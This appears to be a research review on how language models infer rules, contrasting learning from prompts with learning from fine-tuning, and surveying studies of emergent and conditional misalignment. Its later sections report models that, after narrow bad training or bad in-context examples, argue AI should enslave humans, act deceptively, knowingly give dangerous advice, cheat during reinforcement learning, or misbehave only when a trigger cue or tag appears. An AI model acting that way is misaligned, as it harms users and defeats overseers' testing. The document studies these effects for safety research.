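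A model's inconsistent answers to different requests about a puzzle don't show that it had the right rule in mind and failed to apply it. Each request began a new conversation, so the model may have inferred one rule when it wrote the program and a different one when it judged new pairs. In a test of GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles that it had passed before, five different requests exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the same request repeated five times. Much of the inconsistency seems to be ordinary variation between attempts.

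Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, kept the request the same and varied the test grids. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten tests, so that a shortcut would have more chances to fail. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open models they tested, solved at least one test in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%. If a model either applied the right rule perfectly or didn't have it at all, the two figures would be about the same. Qwen got some tests right and others wrong on 70% of the puzzles, as you would expect from a partly correct rule or from mistakes in writing out the grid.

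To see whether three examples were too few, the researchers also trained a small network on the puzzles. It solved all ten tests in 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and in 58% when given 24. The improvement suggests that many of its failures with three examples happened because three weren't enough to determine the rule. Qwen solved all ten tests in 23% of the puzzles, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Qwen had only three examples and no training on these puzzles.

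Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen's internal activity on different puzzles. The activity was more similar for puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside". The model apparently represents something more general than the individual grids, though not mainly the concepts ConceptARC was built around. The researchers have not yet shown that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

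### What reasoning and program search change

Step-by-step reasoning lets a model propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if the first fails, which greatly improves accuracy. On ConceptARC's text puzzles, without Python, o3 got 77% right, while GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, got 15%.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to the intended rule. Beger and colleagues ran o3 on the text puzzles at two levels of effort. Combining their figures for correct and incorrect answers shows what happened to its rules:

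| o3, text puzzles without Python | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 77% |
| Intended rules | 54% | 55% |
| Unintended rules | 21% | 28% |
| Wrong rules | 25% | 17% |

With more reasoning effort, o3 stated fewer rules that failed the examples, but nearly all the rules that replaced them were unintended rules that fit. Each effort level was run only once, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. The pattern still makes sense, because checking a rule against the examples eliminates rules that don't fit but can't distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut that does.

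Program search makes the rule visible, because the program it finds is the rule. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that searches for the programs that best compress the examples. It solved 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles, far below current language models. A preference for short programs also disfavors some shortcuts. For example, counting values, sorting them and choosing the second smallest takes more code than "return the middle cell".

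Even a clear program may not extend to new cases as its designers intended. *PotARCin* compares two published generators, programs that produce new examples of the same ARC puzzle, in which the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. One generator keeps the original three-by-three grids, while the other allows wider grids and divides each row into three regions. Both fit the original examples. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on grids from the broader set of generators, accuracy fell to about 3%. They reasonably argue that no solver could be expected to infer those broader rules.

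ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the examples with interactive games that come with no instructions, so a system has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that carried its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard software. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard software, at 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense older material. The weights hadn't changed, so the lower scores reflected the loss of earlier reasoning as well as any difficulty in working out the rules.

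## The same information in the prompt and in the weights

Most of the experiments so far tested what models do with a prompt, but developers instil most values through training, which changes the weights. A model that infers a rule from examples in its prompt may not infer the same rule when trained on them. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same information in both ways.

### A test with two features

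The partial-exposure test shows a learner three of the four combinations of two features, then asks about the fourth. In 2022, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used it to compare learning from prompts with learning from training. One version has colours, shapes and invented labels:

| | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|
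| Red | hib | hib |
| Blue | ? | fep |

Colour alone predicts the labels in the examples, so a learner that looks for a simple rule calls the blue triangle "fep". A learner that goes by similarity uses both colour and shape. The blue triangle has the same shape as one "hib" and the same colour as the "fep", so this learner is equally likely to give either answer.

Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers on artificial stimuli. Some networks saw the same labels throughout training, so they could store them in their weights, and these networks always followed the rule. Others learned to pick up new labels from the prompt, in training where following the rule and going by similarity worked equally well. When the prompt contained the three combinations, these networks split their answers evenly, as expected if they went by similarity. A network trained on prompts that required the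 rule learned to follow it, so the architecture did not make the even split inevitable.

Language models were more rule-based. Chan and colleagues gave the colours and shapes to models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. Since a model might favour colour anyway, they also used a control prompt with only the red triangle and the blue square, which supports neither feature over the other. For example, if a model went by colour 60% of the time in the control and 80% of the time once the prompt included the red square, the extra 20 points would be evidence of a rule. The difference was almost zero in the smallest model and grew with size. The researchers didn't test what these models learned from training, because that would have required retraining them.

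Researchers have since applied similar tests to tabular models, which predict a missing entry in a table from the other rows. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* (2026) reports results for six of these models and finds that models with similar accuracy can use quite different strategies. Their early layers tended to rely on similarity and their deeper layers on rules.

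### The reversal curse

Chan and colleagues' small networks relied more on rules when generalising from information in their weights than from information in the prompt. Large language models, however, usually generalise better from facts in the prompt. The best-known example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A".

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They included 30 paraphrases of each fact, always with the name and the description in the same order, then asked questions in both orders:

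| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, since reproducing a description word for word is harder than reproducing a name. In the reverse order, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The training data also contained other facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help.

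GPT-4 easily reversed facts given in its prompt, so the reversal curse doesn't come from an inability to make the inference. A likelier cause is that training a model to predict the next token in a sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the description more probable after the name, but doesn't directly make the name more probable after the description.

Because of the reversal curse, whether models followed instructions in their training data also depended on word order. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions to give a particular answer to a particular question. When the instructions mentioned the question first, the models followed more than 80% of them on questions they hadn't practised. When the instructions mentioned the answer first ("Answer with X when you see Y"), the models followed fewer than 7%, probably by chance.

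### Comparing the prompt with fine-tuning

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. They tested the model by checking which of several answers it gave the highest probability. Their datasets included Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, as well as facts about nonsense words, used so that the model couldn't have learned the answers beforehand.

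The reversal dataset had a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In the syllogism dataset, the model might learn that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. It then had to pick "All troff are yomp" from six statements about troff and yomp.

On the celebrity questions, the model was nearly always right when the facts were in its prompt and nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on them. Each question offered four names, so the fine-tuned model did worse than guessing. It preferred names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question, so its near-zero score reflects that preference as well as a failure to make the inference.

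On the nonsense comparisons, putting the information in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning, perhaps because the model's accuracy drops when a long prompt is full of unfamiliar words. Accuracy from the prompt also fell considerably when the celebrities were given nonsense names. On syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance, possibly because word associations are enough to solve some of them, but putting the information in the prompt worked much better.

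Fine-tuning also had some success with reversals in a larger dataset, which described 110 categories of animals and objects under invented names. Other facts in this dataset could help with a reversal. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may be more likely to infer that eagles are a type of bird if it has also learned that eagles have wings. Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better overall, though it barely helped with categories about which the documents gave only one fact. A smaller Gemini model, however, did worse from the prompt than after fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

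Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve the training data. They had a language model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the documents, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset did about as well as putting the original documents in the prompt on the celebrity test, and better on many other tests. However, the model still made the inferences in a prompt, and fine-tuning only had to store the results, such as "glon are less dangerous than femp".

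*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from an overlapping group, suggests that the problem goes beyond reversals. The researchers trained transformers on codebooks that assign a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some entries appeared in a codebook's definition but never in the practice messages. The transformers could recite these entries, and could encode with them when the definition was in the prompt, but almost always failed to encode with them without it. Putting the relevant training document back into the prompt largely solved the problem. This worked well only if training had also included documents that gave practice in using earlier information; without them, accuracy on the unpractised entries was about 6%.

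A model might similarly learn to recite a principle from its training data but fail to apply it. If so, asking the model about its principles would be a poor test of how it will act.

### How the prompt can block learning in the weights

The two kinds of learning also interact when a model trains on text that contains helpful context. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, explain this through the size of the model's errors. Language models usually train on the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token. The pressure to raise that token's logit is

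$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_{\text{correct}}} = 1 - p$$

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 without context and 0.99 when the context makes the answer obvious. The pressure to raise that probability is 0.8 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Training therefore stores much less in the weights when the model can already work out the answer from the context. Russin and colleagues compare this to findings that people generalise well from what they work out in working memory but remember it less well later.

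They also showed that one network can learn in both ways. When their transformers learned categories only by changing their weights, they did better with mixed examples, because long training on one category made them forget the other. Transformers that had learned to learn from the prompt did better when examples of the same category came together. The researchers had partly built in this second advantage by grouping examples that way in earlier training.

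In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found an extreme case of the prompt blocking learning. They wrote 75 invented news items and tested whether Qwen 2.5 models could use them. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Models with at least 3 billion weights did well when the item was in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning. When the models trained on questions and answers they had written about the news, the larger ones did nearly as well in mathematics and coding as they had with the item in the prompt.

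But when each training conversation began with the news item, the models learned almost nothing from the same questions and answers. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing and, like Russin and colleagues, attribute it to the item having already made the answers easy to predict. They warn that textbooks and scientific papers, which often define a concept before using it, could have the same effect. Training documents that state a principle and then apply it could also have this effect.

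The choice of context can also determine which strategy a model learns. *Contrast Matters* (2026) examines fine-tuning with labelled examples in the prompt, on tasks such as translation. Models trained with random examples later made little use of relevant ones, while those trained with very similar examples were more inclined to copy labels and did worse when no similar example was available. Varying how similar the examples were avoided both problems.

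### Whether the gap is a fixed limit

A simple change to the training data can partly overcome the reversal curse, which some researchers have described as a fundamental limit of models that predict the next token. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they raised a one-billion-weight model's success on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%.

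Ma and colleagues also proved that this works in a one-layer transformer. After training only on statements like "Alice's husband is Bob", the network gives every candidate for Bob's wife the same score. When training also includes the added statements, Alice gets the highest score. The proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", so the network already encodes the relation between the two words and training only has to make the network use it. A pre-trained model plausibly encodes a similar relation.

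A model that answers reversed questions correctly may have stored each direction of a fact separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide some words and make the model fill them in. These methods raised accuracy on reversed questions about the celebrities to 86.4% in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and to 45.0% in Gemma-3 4B. Accuracy fell to zero if training never required the model to predict the name that answers the reversed question. Inside the models, a fact and its reversal remained far apart, and a simple classifier found nothing distinctive about the step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored two entries, like a speaker of Evans's toy language who knows a separate axiom for each sentence. But the classifier could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated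 link remains possible.

Models sometimes learn better from fine-tuning on examples than from seeing them in the prompt. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial grammars to 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights. A model succeeded if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average for each family of models was between 0.59 and 0.78. Fine-tuning was also better in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, and its results depended less on which tokens the grammar used.

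This conflicts less with Lampinen and colleagues' results than it seems. New strings from the same grammar test a skill the model has practised many times, whereas a reversal requires it to use a fact in a form it has never practised. Ghosh and colleagues also tested strings from altered grammars. The two methods did equally well on these, but only when the altered grammar was very close to the original. This tie is weak evidence of which method is better at inferring rules, because nobody could infer the altered rules from the original strings, and a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly should reject strings that break it.

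The difficulty of individual strings was positively correlated across the two methods, but the correlation was below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. A prompt with a few examples may therefore predict the early effects of training reasonably well, but the later effects less well.

### From prompts to trained values

The most direct evidence about values comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and trained four open models separately on each of 49 of them. They then tested how training on one value affected the others, using situations in which two values favour different actions. If a model's score for a value rises from *a* to *a*′, the effect is

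$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}$$

For example, if training a model to be kind raises its honesty score from 0.6 to 0.7, *G* is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the training has closed a quarter of the remaining gap. If the score falls, the researchers divide by *a* instead.

They tried to predict these effects from the models before training. For each value, they compared a model's internal activity on responses that supported the value with its activity on responses that opposed it, and took the average difference as a vector. If two values have similar vectors, training on one should also strengthen the other. The best predictions of this kind had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions based on the similarity of the values' written descriptions. Predictions based on the text of the example responses fell in between, so the behaviour itself partly predicts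 the effects.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. No method based on similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than the reverse. Even so, how a model applies values in context predicts the effects of training much better than the names and definitions of those values do.

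Two other papers predict how far trained behaviour will spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that trained misbehaviour spread less to prompts that the model, before fine-tuning, had represented very differently from the training data. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), behaviour trained under a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, spreads less if that prompt is far from the model's default persona. Both prompts and training can bring out a persona, so experiments on prompts may help us understand training here too.

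Prompts are therefore more useful for predicting which behaviours will change together than for predicting whether training will teach a particular inference. A model that draws an inference from its prompt may not draw it after training on the same text. A model that fails to draw it from the prompt may still learn it through training, as happened with artificial grammars and the smaller Gemini model.

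A model that applies a principle well to new cases when the principle is in the prompt will probably do worse if it is instead trained on the principle alone. A developer could have the model write out applications of the principle and train on those. Another option is context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. But *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports that context distillation can raise accuracy even when the prompt contains only generic instructions, so better scores don't prove that the model has learned the prompt's content. To check that, the developer would have to test the model without the prompt on cases that depend on its specific content.

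## Bad advice in one domain and misbehaviour in others

Training a model on one value can change how it applies others, and bad behaviour can spread similarly. In emergent misalignment, a model given bad examples in only one domain behaves badly across many. This bears on whether models infer rules, because bad answers to medical questions fit at least two rules, "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice". Models often follow the broader rule, but surface features of the prompt strongly affect whether they do.

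### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. On questions unrelated to code, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

Two control datasets help explain why. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither caused broad misbehaviour in the original tests. If the model had learned only from the wording of its answers, the two datasets with insecure code should have had the same effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code without assuming bad intentions, whereas only bad intentions explain it in the original dataset.

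Even in this first experiment, the misbehaviour depended partly on the form of the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

In a pre-registered survey, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, according to Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They used new datasets that cause it more consistently than insecure code does, and asked whether a model could learn to behave badly in the training domain alone. It could, but only when they added a penalty for changing in other ways. In simplified form, the model then minimises

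$$-\log p(\text{bad answer} \mid \text{medical question}) + \lambda \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities *p* for answers to other questions differ from the original model's probabilities *p*₀. λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose the original model gave a harmful answer to a cooking question 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 20% of the time. Treating answers as either harmful or harmless, the sum is 0.2 × log 20 + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.99), or about 0.43. It would be zero if the probabilities had stayed the same.

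Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions. The broad one reached a lower training loss, was less sensitive to small disturbances, and had more influence on the model's predictions of pre-training text. This fits the idea that training favours simple solutions, since a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn a condition as well as a behaviour. Gemma had similar difficulty with the condition in base-8 addition.

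In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without the penalty by varying the learning schedule. They hoped that some runs would fit the bad examples equally well but behave better elsewhere, and found no strong run that did. A different method might still find a narrow solution.

The broad rule doesn't apply equally to all prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* measures this with 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, the researchers compared the original model's internal activity with its average activity on the fine-tuning data. The more the two differed, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation for single prompts is probably weaker, because the researchers averaged prompts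 in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each model. The harmfulness of the original models' answers showed almost no such correlation (−0.07), so the pattern comes from the fine-tuning.

The format of the training data also mattered. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, emergent misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The drop makes sense for the medical advice, because code looks less like the test questions. But insecure code also had less effect when rewritten as advice, which looks more like the test questions, so the rewriting itself may have weakened the examples.

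*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that the rate at which a trained persona appears in its training domain often predicts its rate in other domains. At the same rate in the training domain, an unsafe persona spreads further to other domains when fine-tuning changes only the model's early layers.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Developers could try to prevent emergent misalignment by diluting bad training data with good data, or by training on good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and both seemed to work on ordinary test questions. They then added details to the questions that resembled the bad data. For example, they asked models trained on insecure code to answer as a Python string.

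| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions that mention the sea or fish |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
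| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that the user requested for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. A cue brings back harmful advice, extreme views and deception on many topics, as well as insecure code or poisonous recipes. The model has therefore learned something general about how to behave, but surface features of the prompt determine when it applies.

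Diluting the insecure code mostly hid the problem. After a cue, a model trained on data that was only one-fifth insecure code misbehaved nearly as often as one trained on nine-tenths. Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better, reducing misbehaviour to 0.4%, all of it on two of the eight test questions. The last row of the table partly corrects the original finding that a legitimate purpose prevents emergent misalignment, although GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment in that case (0.3%).

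Conditional misalignment is hard to test for without knowing what was wrong with the training data, because a model looks safest on the questions least like the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed its misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but on some tests in which it acted as an agent, up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained.

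### Bad examples in a prompt

A prompt can cause emergent misalignment without any change to the weights. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) prompted 11 models with 16 example questions and bad answers from one domain: medicine, finance or extreme sports. They then asked one of 48 open-ended questions, leaving out any from the same domain as the examples. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment.

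The models gave almost no misaligned answers without the examples. With them, the rate was 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 6.4% for Grok 4 and 1.6% for Kimi K2 Thinking, while two Qwen models gave none. The researchers also replaced the harmful advice with common misconceptions and superstitions, after removing any that might be dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of the nine models in this test, at 24.2%, and gave some misaligned answers after only two such examples.

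Larger models were often more susceptible. In nine comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger one gave misaligned answers more often in five and less often in one, with no clear difference in the other three. Afonin and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better, including in unwanted ways. Step-by-step reasoning didn't protect the models. Gemini 3 Flash gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time with reasoning and 12.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

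The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the kind of falsehood in the examples. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 32.6% of the time after examples of conspiracy theories, but 3.1% of the time after logical falsehoods, such as the claim that some positive numbers aren't positive. Both sets consist of false answers, so a model that had inferred only the rule "answer falsely" should have treated them alike. Conspiracy theories are stronger evidence of what kind of speaker is answering than logical falsehoods are.

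Mixing in true answers reduced the effect more than proportionally. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misbehaviour fell from 24.2% to 7.9% when three-quarters of the examples were false, and to 1.6% when half were false. If the rate had fallen in proportion to the share of false examples, it would have been about 18% at three-quarters. A few true answers seem to count as evidence that the speaker is not consistently wrong.

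Afonin and colleagues put 64 examples of insecure code, which started this line of research, in a prompt before the questions and found no misaligned answers in any of the four models they tested. Qwen3 Max answered a question about a hangover with code, so it had copied the format of the examples rather than their carelessness.

To explain the misbehaviour, Afonin and colleagues propose that models learn two aims in training, to be safe and to follow the context, and that bad examples bring these into conflict. They read the reasoning behind 264 misaligned answers, and 67% of it mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In some cases the model worked out that an answer could be fatal and gave it anyway to stay consistent with the examples. They then told the models which aim to put first:

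| Model | No instruction | Safety first | Context first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

The instructions had roughly the predicted effects, except that telling Grok 4 to follow the context did not increase its misbehaviour. The drop for Gemini 3 Pro is striking because all 16 false examples were still in its context. The examples evidently changed which behaviour the model selected without removing its ability to answer safely.

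### The same advice as an example or a document

Each example in Afonin and colleagues' prompts was a question with an answer, and the prompt ended with a question for the model to answer. The model therefore read harmful text and also had a pattern to continue. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors by presenting the same eight pieces of harmful advice, word for word, either as earlier answers to continue or as documents to consult.

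The researchers repeated this with ten different sets of advice on finance and ten on extreme sports, and put 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro each time. With financial advice, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after examples and 0.6% after documents. With sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. Misalignment was higher after examples for every set, and the gap hardly changed when the researchers kept only the 35 questions with no connection to money, physical risk, health or crime. The gap therefore can't be explained by the model carrying over advice about money to other questions about money.

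Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation step by step, using one set of financial advice:

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| As questions and answers to continue | 37.5% |
| As questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| As questions and answers from other people's cases | 0.8% |
| As a log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| As a log, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
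| As documents | 0% |
| As documents, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when the labels made clear that the answers weren't examples to follow. This counts against the simplest kind of surface matching, in which similar formatting would be enough. The instruction to continue wasn't enough either, since it produced no misaligned answers when safe advice of the same length replaced the harmful advice. Gemini needed both harmful content and a cue to treat it as its own way of answering.

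The apparent source of the text mattered much more for Grok 4.1 than for Gemini. Liu and colleagues put the financial advice either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and again added the instruction to continue. Gemini gave misaligned answers 52.4% of the time when the advice was in the assistant's turns and 44.8% when it was in the tool output. For Grok 4.1, the rates were 35.2% and 1.0%.

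GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers with either examples or documents. However, Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from each model, and a model that misbehaved 5% of the time would give no misaligned answers in a sample that size about one time in five. The results therefore rule out an effect as large as Gemini's but not a small one. Most of the open models tested refused to continue the reckless examples or became incoherent.

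### Harmless facts about one person

Harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour in other domains. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. It then behaved as though it were living in the nineteenth century, and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. They also made a dataset of 90 harmless personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography. No single detail identifies Hitler, but a model fine-tuned on them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

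Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a similar effect from the prompt alone. They gave Llama 3.3 70B some of these details as questions and answers, such as a birthplace near the German border, and then asked for its name, birthplace, year of birth and parents' names. With about six details, half of its answers matched Hitler's. With 15, nearly all did. On five questions unrelated to the details, the model's alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. One of the five asked it to choose dinner guests from history, and a persona could easily change that answer. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from 91 to 74.

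The details contained no harmful advice or opinions for the model to copy. To answer unrelated questions badly, it had to infer who the details described and use what it had learned about that person in training. A fuller study by Kim, Berczi and Ududec reports the same pattern for nine personas and thirteen models. The models passed 50% after 3 to 10 facts.

Berczi and colleagues explain the sudden change with a formula from Bigelow and colleagues, who treat a persona as a hypothesis about who is speaking. Each example is evidence for the hypothesis, and the log-odds that the model adopts it are

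$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here *b* is the log-odds before any examples, *N* is the number of examples, and γ and α determine how much each further example adds. The last term is for steering the model with a vector for the persona, at strength *m*. Suppose *b* is −5, γ is 2, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. The log-odds are then −5 + 2√*N*:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
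|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 9 | 1 | 73% |
| 16 | 3 | 95% |

The probability reaches 50% when 2√*N* equals 5, at about six examples. A steering vector that added 1 to the log-odds would reduce this to four. The evidence accumulates gradually, and more slowly with each example, but the probability changes quickly as the log-odds pass zero.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. The prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no answers that matched the persona. They left some steering strengths out when fitting the formula, and its predictions for those strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The fit is very good, but the formula has four adjustable numbers and describes averages over many prompts. It also fitted a task with rearranged sentiment labels,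 where there is no character to infer. The formula therefore describes how a model moves from one hypothesis to another, but a good fit doesn't show that the hypothesis is a character.

It also predicts that more examples always strengthen the effect. In one test by Liu and colleagues, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers fell from about 40% with eight pieces of financial advice to 8% with 64, as the model refused more often. They used only one set of examples, so the particular advice may have caused the drop. Alternatively, many reckless answers in a row may make a harmful prompt easier to recognise.

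### Tags and other surface cues

A persona that a model infers from the meaning of its examples can still depend on their formatting. Berczi and colleagues mixed the details about Hitler with an equal number of normal AI assistant answers, and tagged only the Hitler details. Llama then answered as Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the question had tags, and stayed closer to the normal assistant when it didn't. When they tagged the assistant's answers instead, the effect reversed. The tags had no meaning outside the prompt, so the model had learned from the examples alone which persona went with which format.

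Fine-tuning can create the same kind of division. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when a question had tags, and then put normal assistant answers in the prompt as counter-evidence. Tagged counter-evidence reduced the share of Hitler answers from 60% to 0%. With untagged counter-evidence, the share rose to 72%. The researchers conclude that the model keeps separate beliefs for tagged and untagged text. That would explain why untagged evidence didn't weaken the persona, but not why the persona became stronger. If each figure comes from 100 answers, as in their other tests, the rise could be chance.

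They add a term for fine-tuning to the log-odds, on the theory that training and prompts change the same underlying belief:

$$\log O(\text{persona}) = \text{prior} + \Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \Delta_{\text{prompt}}$$

In GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned without tags, counter-evidence in the prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but 14% after five. You would expect this if longer training increases the middle term until a prompt can no longer outweigh it.

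However, as with the reversal curse, training and prompts can have different effects. Putting up to 90 examples of outdated bird names, German cities or Israeli dishes in a prompt produced essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on such data does change it. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only bring out a persona that pre-training text describes well, and a list of old bird names points to a period rather than a particular person.

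Some cues seem to work through wording alone. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler dataset with an added instruction about role-playing, which was meant to explain the odd answers so that the persona wouldn't appear without it. The persona mostly stayed hidden when the test prompt had no instruction, but when given the training instruction, the model nearly always said its name was Hitler. In some models, the persona also appeared after instructions with the opposite meaning and after unrelated ones that shared a few words with the original. A model that understood the instruction as a condition should not have responded to its opposite. Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different training instruction, the persona appeared only after very similar wording.

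### A character, a pattern or a conflict

The experiments suggest three explanations of emergent misalignment. The model may infer a character who would give the answers it has seen, it may continue a pattern, or its training to follow the context may outweigh its training to be safe.

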